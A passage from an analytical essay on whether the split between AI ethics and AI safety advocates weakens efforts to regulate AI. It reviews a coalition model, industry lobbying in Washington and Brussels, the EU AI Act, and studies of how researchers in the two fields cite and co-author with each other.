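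The other two causes are mistakes about the opponent's strength. Defeatists think *s* is enormous. If members of the two blocs believed their opponent was 20 times as strong, they would expect merging to raise their chances by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the yearly benefit would have to be about 21 times the cost even with the lower *r*. Complacent members think *s* is tiny and victory is nearly certain anyway, so Park and Tegmark conclude that they see too little gain to bother. With three opposing parts, the formula implies that anyone who puts *s* below 0.85 would even expect merging to do harm.

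These five failings describe the uninvolved public better than the two camps. A safety advocate who worries about the next century is hardly myopic, and an ethics advocate who has spent a decade fighting biased software is not waiting to see. An ethics advocate who considers loss of control a negligible risk would count as naive, but that presupposes the risk is significant, which is what the camps dispute. Advocates may also refuse to join a coalition for reasons other than underestimating AI. An ethics group may fear that joining would dilute its own priorities, or that a safety group funded by AI fortunes is an opponent.

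Park and Tegmark's main example of waiting too long could annoy a potential ally, Emily Bender. They write that in 2022 many digital artists heard that AI art was overhyped and decided to wait. Within a year, image generators had improved a great deal and many artists had lost income. The paper reproduces a post by Bender advertising a podcast episode called "Is AI Art Actually Art?", along with posts by two artists, one torn about whether to resist and one shocked by the result. This is weak evidence that sceptics persuaded artists to wait, or that acting earlier would have helped.

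### The assumptions about merging

In the model, two parts that merge keep all their combined strength, but real organisations spend time negotiating, drop some of their demands, and lose supporters who can't stand the new allies. Park and Tegmark don't calculate how much strength a movement could lose before merging stopped being worthwhile, but their formula can be used to estimate it. With three opposing parts and *s* = 2, two separate blocs win 24% of the time, and a merged bloc does better than that unless it loses more than about 35% of its combined strength. Against an equally strong opponent, the limit falls to about 10%.

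Economists who study contests have long considered such losses a serious problem. Konrad and Kovenock (2008), in *The Alliance Formation Puzzle and Capacity Constraints*, start from the view that alliances suffer from a collective action problem, because each member is tempted to let the others do the work, and from possible conflict among the allies over the winnings. They show that limited budgets of an intermediate size can overcome these disadvantages. Their result explains why some alliances form, but it doesn't suggest that all of them should.

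Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) tested the problem in a laboratory contest with three players. Weakly motivated players had a reason to join an alliance and free-ride on strongly motivated players, who therefore preferred to stand alone. But there was also evidence that people put in more effort in alliances they had chosen to form. The first finding is a reason for the two camps to be wary of partners who sign a joint letter and then do nothing. The second is a reason for funders not to push groups into coalitions they didn't choose.

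The model also rules out free-riding on the coalition. Any member can veto the merger for everybody, so nobody can enjoy the better odds without making the sacrifices that joining requires. In politics, free-riding is easy. If a group of safety organisations wins an audit law, an ethics organisation that never joined can still use the audits. This makes real people less willing to join than the inequality implies.

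The veto also makes uniting look harder than it is, because willing groups can usually go ahead without the unwilling ones. In the example with *s* = 2, a movement in three parts raises its chances from 11% to 24% by reorganising into two. Requiring unanimity creates another problem, which Park and Tegmark don't discuss. They check whether everyone voting for unity is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by changing only their own vote. Everyone voting against unity is also an equilibrium, because one person's change of vote achieves nothing while the others still object. So a movement could stay divided just because its members expected each other to refuse, even if they had none of the five failings.

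The assumption I find hardest to accept is that parts fight one at a time, with no help from parts that haven't merged with them. This is a fair picture of armies several days' march apart, but lobbying groups can press the same legislator on the same bill, and each group's effort counts even if they have never spoken to each other. The model therefore compares a merger only with isolation. It doesn't cover parallel action or issue alliances, which are the main alternatives to a standing coalition.

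One of Park and Tegmark's examples illustrates how one part of the movement could strengthen another without merging with it. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of film and television writers, won contract protections against AI after a strike of nearly five months. Park and Tegmark expected this to help the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which was still negotiating its own contract.

Finally, victory in the model is a single event that benefits every member. Members can value it differently, but they can't disagree about how to use it. A coalition that wins a new regulator still has to decide whether its staff focus on hiring software or on AI models that break out of test environments. These uses partly compete for one budget, and a group that expects to lose that argument has a smaller *b* from the start.

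### The historical evidence

Park and Tegmark collect statements by leaders of the AI industry that could encourage each of the five failings. For complacency they quote Andrew Ng, a former head of research at Baidu, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. For myopia they quote Mark Zuckerberg, who said that familiar misuses of AI would be a big set of challenges whether or not there was an existential crisis "sometime down the road". They add that such statements don't prove anyone intended to divide the opposition. The caveat is necessary because many ethics advocates believe roughly what Zuckerberg said.

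The defeatism entry includes Dario Amodei, who argued in 2023 that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people without scruples would build it. His later call for binding federal rules makes him hard to place on either side of the model.

The corporate cases are older. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola and the Dixie Cup Company, created Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity. In its most famous advertisement, a Native American man sheds a tear at a landscape full of rubbish. One slogan was "People start pollution. People can stop it." Park and Tegmark argue that the campaign moved responsibility for packaging waste from producers to individuals, and that it divided environmentalists into those who wanted to clean up litter immediately and those who saw this as a distraction from reducing packaging.

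The second case is plastic recycling. An industry body whose members included Exxon, Dow and DuPont set up the Council for Solid Waste Solutions to promote recycling. The industry quietly lobbied most US states to require the triangle of arrows on all plastic, including kinds that nobody can recycle. Yet scientists had warned plastics executives in 1973 that recycling was "costly" and sorting "infeasible", and less than 10% of plastic is successfully recycled. Park and Tegmark say the industry again split people who wanted to recycle now from those who wanted less plastic.

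Both cases are good evidence that companies promote small remedies to avoid large ones, but weaker evidence about division among their opponents. Park and Tegmark give no figures for how many environmentalists fell out over litter or recycling, and no reason to think that a united movement would have won laws against disposable packaging. The cases may also be awkward for a coalition. In both, industry misled the people working on the immediate problem, and an ethics advocate might expect a safety advocate to see ethics work as a distraction of this kind. In 2023 the DAIR researchers made the opposite argument, that talk of distant catastrophe was the distraction.

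The military cases fit the mathematics better. In 1796–97 Napoleon's 38,000 men beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops by defeating the Piedmontese first and then the Austrians. In North Africa during the Second World War, 36,000 British troops routed an Italian force about four times as large, whose positions were too far apart to support each other.

The third case, the First Balkan War, is more complicated. In 1912 the Ottoman Empire split up its field armies and lost to a league of Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro and Serbia. Park and Tegmark use the war to show the danger of dividing one's forces, but the winners were an alliance of four separate states. By the summer of 1913 Bulgaria was at war with the other three over the territory the league had won.

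## Essays arguing that the split helps opponents of regulation

Park and Tegmark used a model to work out when division should weaken a movement. Several essayists argue from events in Washington and Brussels that division has already weakened the movement to regulate AI.

### A senator's tweet and thirty lobbyists

An early version of the claim appeared in Fortune two months after the pause letter. In *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical A.I. principles*, Wallach (2023), an ethicist at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, warned that when the field of AI ethics looks divided, "vested interests" find it easier to brush ethical considerations aside altogether. His example was a Twitter exchange that began when Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote about ChatGPT, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Researchers and ethicists replied that he misunderstood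 the technology, indulged in futuristic hype and drew attention to the wrong issues. Murphy retorted that one critic was trying to stop people like him from joining the conversation.

Wallach thought both had a point. He sorted worries about AI into three "baskets": social justice and human rights, threats to human existence, and handing decisions to machines such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. He called himself a friendly sceptic about the second. The third is the interesting one for a coalition because it belongs to neither camp. Autonomous weapons, for example, already exist, and the trouble with them is that humans may lose control.

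The Murphy episode is weak evidence that the split helps opponents of regulation. It shows that a quarrel can annoy a sympathetic legislator, but it involves no vested interest, and Wallach does not suggest that Murphy dropped the subject.

Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer and counts himself a member of the safety community, made this argument in May 2024 in *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Ethics advocates such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji were complaining that safety groups had stepped up their advocacy in Washington and were distracting people from present harms. Hashim replied that the technology industry was spending far more than either camp to avoid regulation of any kind. IBM had about ten full-time lobbyists on AI, and a trade association had apparently just led a successful campaign to kill Connecticut's AI bill. Workday,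 which Derek Mobley is suing, was helping to shape other state laws.

Hashim counted the lobbyists in Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* (2024). In the first quarter of 2024, Meta spent $7.64 million on lobbying of all kinds and had 30 lobbyists working on AI, while Microsoft had 68. Two safety groups, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, spent about $187,500 between them. The Mozilla Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose concerns are closer to those of the ethics camp, spent $40,000.

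Meta spent about 34 times as much on lobbying as those four nonprofits combined. Companies don't have to break their lobbying down by subject, so the ratio probably exaggerates the gap on AI, but the gap is still far too wide for the advocates to close by pooling their money. If lobbying budgets measured strength in Park and Tegmark's model, an opponent 34 times as strong and split into three parts would beat even a united movement more than 99.9% of the time. The case for joining forces therefore has to rest on things other than money, such as which legislators will take a group's calls.

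Hashim quotes Todd Young, an Indiana Republican legislator whom the industry seems to have won over. Young told Politico that he was "apprehensive about constraining innovation" and that people grew more comfortable with the government's existing measures as they learned about the models. Hashim suspects that they were learning from lobbyists. That may be so, but Young did not mention any quarrel among advocates.

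### Who is shouting at whom

A month later Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, examined the quarrel more closely. He found that demands for the other side to leave the limelight came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention. Meredith Whittaker, for example, had called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to ethics work, but they did object to ethicists who wanted them to stop talking.

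He also accused Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres of cutting a quotation to make the other side look worse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that machines replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres left out that last clause.

However, the lopsidedness depends on what one counts. Arnold and Toner wrote that many safety advocates play down or ignore existing harms as trivial beside the catastrophe they fear. People who ignore a subject have no need to ask others to stop discussing it, so an ethics advocate could accept Häggström's observation and still feel that the contempt is mutual.

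Häggström adds a third group, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that caution and regulation will delay AI's benefits. They include Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Any two of the three groups could ally against the third, and Häggström found that people had proposed all three alliances.

- Ethics and accelerationism joined forces, a little awkwardly, at a public debate in June 2023. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI poses no existential risk.
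- Torres puts safety advocates and accelerationists together, because both grew out of the same futurist movements. On this theory, even the people now asking for a slowdown will rejoin the race once they believe that AI is under control.
- Häggström himself wants ethics and safety to combine against the accelerationists.

Häggström used to find Torres's pairing absurd, but he now concedes that it has some support, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI.

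Many ethics advocates are closer to LeCun than to Bengio on whether AI might kill everyone, but closer to Bengio on whether legislatures should restrain AI companies.

In an August 2024 Lawfare essay, Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that the camps, by attacking each other, "are helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". They pointed to dozens of AI bills that had stalled in Congress and to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's AI forums, which produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment. The resulting plan proposed $32 billion a year for AI research and development, according to Transformer. TechNet, an industry association, liked the plan, while Venkatasubramanian said he felt betrayed.

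Besides audits, disclosure and liability, they proposed raising public-sector pay and speeding up federal hiring, so that agencies have staff who understand AI. They also proposed investing in the science of measuring AI systems, since existing tests follow no common standard and a marketing team can pick a few flattering results. Finally, they wanted a public system for tracking AI incidents, backed by investigators, like the one in aviation. They expected serious opposition to such a system, based on the fight over disclosure rules in cybersecurity, so they thought support from every kind of advocate might matter especially there.

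### Three claims that need different evidence

The essays tend to conflate three claims: that opponents of regulation benefit from the split, that they encourage it, and that a united movement would have won.

Opponents of regulation could benefit from the split without doing anything. Evidence that they do would be a legislator who gave the quarrel as a reason for not acting, or a lobbyist who quoted one camp to discredit the other. The closest example in these essays is Murphy's irritation, but Murphy wanted safeguards.

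Showing that opponents of regulation encourage the split would require evidence of what they did, and preferably why. An internal memo describing such a strategy would settle the question. Payments to the people in one camp who criticize the other most harshly would be suggestive, as would a company's repeated praise for whichever camp threatened it less.

None of the four essays makes the comparison needed to show that unity would have changed an outcome. Such a comparison might involve two similar bills, only one of which had both camps behind it, or a bill that lost narrowly because of legislators whom the missing camp could have persuaded. The stalled bills that Arnold and Toner cite show that advocates were losing, but Congress lets most bills on most subjects die, and Arnold and Toner admit that regulating AI over industry's objections "was always going to be a tall order".

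### What Nick Clegg said

Hashim's evidence that companies encourage the split is a remark by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. According to the Transformer essay, Clegg set aside "speculative future risks" in favour of "current problems", such as making AI-generated content detectable. Hashim doubted that Meta in particular cared about present harms, and suggested that stoking infighting might be a good way to stop any regulation.

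The words about current problems come from a tweet Clegg posted on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The tweet as DailyAI (2023) reproduces it lacks the phrase about speculative risks, but Clegg said much the same thing elsewhere that week. According to The Independent, he told the BBC that "proximate challenges" must not be "crowded out" by futuristic predictions. He also said that people who worry too much about remote dangers "spend less time worrying about stuff right here in front of you".

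Clegg, a Meta executive, used the distraction argument that ethics advocates had been making since the spring, but that doesn't show he wanted to set the two camps against each other. In July he had called chatbots such as ChatGPT "quite stupid" (Fortune, 2023), so he may have thought the extreme scenarios were silly. He also had a commercial motive that didn't depend on a quarrel among advocates. Meta had just released its Llama 2 model for others to download, and rules on the models themselves would have applied to Meta. Clegg preferred governments to regulate "use cases", which would shift much of the burden to the people and companies using the models.

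He wasn't trying to win over the ethics camp either. He complained about "hand-waving new institutions and restrictions" and compared fears about AI with past panics over the radio and the bicycle. Ethics advocates would not have had his support for new laws.

Another problem with reading a strategy into such remarks is that companies have supported both camps. Five months before Clegg's tweet, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the warning about extinction, which many ethics advocates regarded as advertising. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar complaint about talk of artificial general intelligence. An ethics advocate could reverse Hashim's reasoning and ask why OpenAI was so keen to encourage the safety camp. Other opponents of regulation don't try to play the camps off against each other. Andreessen's manifesto lists both as the enemy, which if anything gives them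 a reason to unite.

A better example of company money dividing advocates came in 2026. Some child safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition once they realised that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The funding is not in doubt, but OpenAI presumably wanted a coalition it could accept, and the groups left because of the funding itself.

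### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best available test of the claim that unity is necessary, because the two camps were arguing most fiercely while legislators finished it. The Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, bans a few uses of AI and regulates others that it considers high-risk, such as hiring. General-purpose models, like the one behind ChatGPT, fitted this scheme badly because one model can have thousands of uses.

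The ethics and safety camps initially sought different things from the EU AI Act. In November 2021, more than a hundred civil society groups asked for bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and remote biometric identification in public places, along with duties on deployers and ways for affected people to seek redress. The Future of Life Institute was lobbying for the Act to cover general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023, weeks after Gebru and the institute had clashed over the pause letter, AI Now called for the same coverage, for different reasons, in a brief backed by Gebru and others. AI Now wanted developers to be responsible for problems such as biased training data, and not to pass that responsibility to customers with a legal disclaimer.

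Clegg argued that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone. This was the obvious argument for dividing the two camps, since ethics advocates care so much about uses. Prominent ethics advocates rejected it even though the camps had no joint letter or platform, which bears on the claim that opponents of regulation benefit from the split.

Industry had far more access than either camp. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reported that corporate interests accounted for 66% of meetings on AI involving members of the European Parliament in 2023, up from 56% in 2019–22. The figure for senior Commission officials was 86%. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and meeting counts don't show what anyone agreed to. A joint coalition wouldn't necessarily have improved these figures, since an ethics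 group and a safety group that visit an official together hold one meeting instead of two.

The hardest fight came that autumn, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on foundation models, the usual name for general-purpose models at the time. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the paper called for codes of conduct without an initial sanctions regime. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed intense lobbying by the large American companies and noted that some European AI firms had joined them, including France's Mistral AI, which had opened a lobbying office over the summer. Hashim thought that Mistral's ties to President Emmanuel Macron had almost caused the whole Act to fail.

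Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and it came into force the following August. The ethics camp got some of what it wanted. The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and it requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. But police may still use live facial recognition to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, and the ban on predictive policing covers only predictions based solely on profiling. For the safety camp, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly documentation and a summary of their training data.

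Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* calls most of the duties on general-purpose models "severely watered down". They are weaker than Parliament wanted but stronger than the three governments wanted, since the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The two camps quarrelled and still won a law, the EU's AI Act, with something in it for each of them. This refutes the strongest form of the claim, that a divided movement can't win. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, goes further and treats the Act as proof that the camps complement each other and benefit from shared attention. That reads too much into one case, which had several advantages. The Commission had written its proposal before ChatGPT and the pause letter, and European legislators were very likely to pass something.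 American advocates had no such bill to improve, so the Act is weaker evidence about Congress.

The record of the European negotiations gives no particular reason to think that a joint front would have won more, though it might have moved a wavering government. The obstacles to the model rules were the French, German and Italian governments, which had their own AI companies to protect, and an alliance of campaigners in Brussels would have had little influence over them. On facial recognition, ethics groups faced governments that wanted their police to be able to use it. Safety groups had no special influence over those governments, and perhaps little wish to use what influence they had.

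### What happened after the vote

Unity might have mattered more after the AI Act passed. The Act left much of the detail for general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which helps developers comply. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), a Euronews article, covers a report that large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. The US government's mission to the EU also objected to the code. The Commission then proposed a "Digital Omnibus" of amendments to the AI Act and other digital laws. According to The Good Lobby (2026), campaigners examined eight major changes, and seven closely matched the positions of big technology companies.

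This technical work continues for years after media coverage ends. An issue alliance that disbands when a law passes will miss it, which is one of the better arguments for a standing coalition. The industry has kept lobbying. The digital sector's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), and the number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The €73 million for 2026 in Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026) covers only large technology companies, so it doesn't mean that spending has halved.

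At least one prominent European AI ethics group has moved closer to the safety camp's focus on long-term risk, in a way that a safety group could work with. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) commits the organisation to taking long-term risks seriously but rejects a debate fixated on superintelligence, on the grounds that existing models already need urgent governance.

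### Washington in 2026

American lobbying has grown even faster since Hashim counted it. Anthropic spent $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 and $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending rose from $340,000 to $1.53 million over the same period. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, which brings the total in the three companies' filings to $5.79 million. A watchdog group's total is higher, at $7.5 million, because it uses different accounting methods. Fortune (2026) reports that six leading AI companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, about one for every two members of Congress.

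But it has become harder to treat these sums as the strength of one side, because a company can lobby for a rule as well as against one. Anthropic's filing included AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls and a bill to make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. That was roughly true in 2024 but false by the autumn of 2026, when the pro-regulation group Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, against $125 million for Leading the Future (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026)).

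Writers since 2024 have drawn different conclusions from the argument. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* repeats it and calls for an "unlikely coalition" against an industry whose lobbying has spread through federal and state politics. In *The enemy of my enemy is…also my enemy?*, Alix, who runs the podcast and newsletter Computer Says Maybe, rejects any version that treats Anthropic as an ally. Alix wrote the essay in May 2026, after Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon and signed a deal for computing power tied to a data centre in Memphis, where residents complain about the fumes. Alix uses the journalist Karen Hao's phrase "clean coal AI" for a more palatable story about the same expansion. The criticism isn't aimed at independent safety groups, but it would apply to any coalition that relied on Anthropic's money.

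By spring 2026, Hashim no longer worried mainly that the camps were fighting each other. A popular movement against AI had formed around environmental and labour groups, and safety concerns were "a very junior partner" in it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centres. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced it, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. Hashim still thought that joining this movement might be the only way to get existential risk heard, but he called the coalition's foundations "shaky".

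*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in March a Public First committee, using money from the safety side, spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina fend off Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. A reader of Hashim's newsletter predicted that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic forever because of it. If so, a group that wants more regulation deepened the split without any help from its opponents.

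Leicht explains industry's strength differently in *The Devil You Know*. He argues that the technology investors allied with the political right bring money but hardly any votes. They can therefore win favours on subjects that few voters care about, as the cryptocurrency industry did, but have to bargain with groups that have more electoral weight once a subject touches jobs or children. On this account, advocates were losing in 2024 largely because few voters were paying attention, and a truce between two groups of experts would not have changed that.

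The 2026 midterms fit Leicht's explanation fairly well. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll that NDTV Profit cites. Democrats in Texas and Ohio won by campaigning against data centres, after safety donors and progressives had fought each other in that year's primaries.

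## What studies of papers and public attention show about the split

Most essays about the split rely on tweets, quotations and lobbying totals, but a few researchers have tried to measure it. Some studied who writes papers with whom, or how papers from one camp treat the other. Others tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

### Who writes papers with whom

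The largest count of papers is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. This left 11,831 papers, which they cut to 6,442 by using a language model to remove irrelevant ones. They classed a paper as "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

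Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links among the remaining 4,564 people, 83.1% joined two members of the same camp. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, around half of the links would.

The real separation is probably smaller than that suggests, partly because of the keywords. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "hate speech". Someone who builds a hate speech detector therefore counts as an ethics researcher, and someone who studies jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) counts as a safety researcher, though neither need have a view on extinction or corporate power. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics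 ones. The language model removed most of these mistakes, and two human checkers agreed with over 90% of its decisions in a sample of 120. But the model was used only to filter out papers, and the keywords still determined which side each remaining paper was on.

The labels are also somewhat circular, because the same papers determine both an author's camp and the author's links. Writing a safety paper together moves both people towards the safety label, which makes co-authors look alike. Taken strictly, the rules make it impossible for a purely safety author to have written with a purely ethics author, since their joint paper would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. The cross-camp links must therefore involve mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network and whom the calculation placed on one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels a thousand times and found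 that the real network clustered significantly more than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also removes the built-in likeness between co-authors, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the way authors were sorted into camps.

The study is also well known for the result that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the camps, though its detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two camps. With the labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. In any field, a few people write with many others, and most paths between any two groups run through them. bradleclerc reads the study as showing that the camps lose all connection once the top 1% of bridging authors are gone. The study actually found that the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero after 100 authors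 were removed, as it did in the shuffled networks. The top 5% still carried 81.8%.

The evidence on distance is better, though the effect is modest. Co-authorship paths of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. At seven steps, the gap is no longer significant. Ethics researchers are also far from each other, with only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs connected within five steps. Part of the apparent separation between the two communities may therefore come from how scattered ethics researchers are.

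Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, so the safety researchers in their study are people who publish at mainstream conferences. Many of those who write about loss of control on blogs won't be included. The study is therefore decent evidence that papers seldom combine the vocabularies of ethics and safety research, but much weaker evidence about the people who argue over regulation.

### Ignoring each other

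Co-authorship data can't show whether researchers are in conflict or have simply never heard of each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore examined how papers in each field discuss the other, using about 3,550 papers split evenly between the two. The ethics half is everything published at the field's two main conferences since 2018. The safety half includes preprints from 35 laboratories, institutes and other groups, so it covers some of the people missing from the conference data.

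A language model scored each paper on how much it engages with the tensions between the fields and how much it integrates the other side's concerns. Classifying each score as high or low gives four modes of engagement.

| Mode | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaves the tension alone, perhaps with a passing mention of the other field | 96.0% | 94.8% |
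| Compartmentalized coexistence | Sets the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing how they conflict | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | Engages with the disagreement and looks for shared problems | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's framing | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |

Altogether, 95.4% of papers fall under disengagement, 72 under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. Most of the disengaged papers probably just have another subject, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal. Someone proving a theorem about noisy data has no reason to mention the ethics of facial recognition. It would help to know how often other neighbouring fields discuss each other.

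The confrontations come mainly from the ethics side, and Häggström found the same in public statements. An ethics paper is more than four times as likely as a safety paper to reject the other field's framing. This difference is statistically solid, but it rests on 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. The ethics papers typically argue that fears about loss of control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack, or that a focus on future threats hides the damage current systems have done. Safety papers are about twice as likely to accept the other field alongside their own or to try to connect the two. They also mention the other field more often (40% do, against 25% of ethics papers), but usually only superficially. An ethics advocate might well prefer an honest attack to a sentence listing fairness among other important topics.

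### What the papers have in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the risks and remedies that the papers discuss. Researchers in both fields are interested in evaluation, governance and transparency, though for different reasons.

Papers in both fields complain that tests don't measure what people think they measure. One ethics paper, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, objects that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they claim to measure. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only be detecting the word "not". In both fields, about three quarters of the papers that engage with or integrate the other field are concerned with whether claims about safety have good evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the largest opportunity for bridging the fields is a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

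Researchers in both fields worry about poor international coordination and missing standards in AI governance. Ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold somebody accountable, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems reliable throughout their use. Researchers in both fields also want to know what is in a model's training data. Ethics researchers look for copyrighted or abusive material, while safety researchers want to know what a model has memorised and how its data affects what it can do.

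The two camps overlap little on technical work. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. The bridging papers mainly discuss values, such as whose moral judgement a chatbot should follow. The camps also argue most about values. Questions of values and rewards come up in about a third of both the bridging and the confronting papers, but in only a tenth of the rest.

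The most important result for a political alliance concerns public oversight, which includes auditing and incident reporting. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side discuss it, compared with one of the 21 from the ethics side. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that confront the safety camp also discuss it. So ethics papers that discuss oversight more often confront the safety camp than write about cooperating with it.

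These counts have weaknesses, several of which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. They treat the two camps as entirely separate, and they leave out blogs and the newer "sociotechnical safety" work that spans both. They also rely on a language model to classify papers, and the human check on it was not fully independent. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of that increase may come from the model's influence on their judgement.

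The checked papers included all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the thousands it had called disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could have misclassified up to about 3% of the disengaged papers, or about 100 papers, which is more than the total number of bridging papers. The finding that nearly everyone is disengaged would still hold, but the exact numbers of bridges and confrontations could be wrong. Another language model coded the themes for the later analysis, and nobody compared its coding with an independent human judgement.

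### Quieter than the essays suggest

Fewer than one in a hundred AI ethics and AI safety papers confronts the other camp. Essayists who argue that the split helps opponents of regulation tend to picture the two movements exhausting each other. bradleclerc compares them to two goalkeepers arguing over which end to defend while somebody walks the ball into the net. If the split in research hurts the movement for regulation, it is probably because the two camps don't work together on projects such as joint standards for evaluation, and a truce would not produce that work.

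Public debate may be nastier than published research for several reasons. Peer reviewers remove insults. Journalists who write about extinction look for a critic to quote, and a few well-known people supply most of the quotations, so a quarrel among perhaps a dozen people can look like a conflict between two fields. Legislators meet the advocates and read the news but seldom see conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges on social media deepen the division. They also suggest that the main causes of open confrontation may be funding, lobbying and geopolitics, which their study doesn't cover.

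*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage leans towards tangible social harms. For example, misinformation ranks higher in the news than in academic papers on AI risk, where it ranks seventh.

The closest evidence from social media is about the dispute between supporters and opponents of AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to label more than 335,000 posts and found that 35.6% of posts in pro-AI communities and 29.1% in anti-AI communities were toxic. General AI forums were far more civil, and two thirds of the toxic posts there attacked AI systems and companies, whereas abuse in the polarised communities was mostly aimed at people. Ethics and safety advocates would both count as critics of AI here, so the study doesn't measure their dispute, but it suggests that once people sort themselves into sides online, they attack each other more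 than the companies.

### Does worry about extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction argument, about public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

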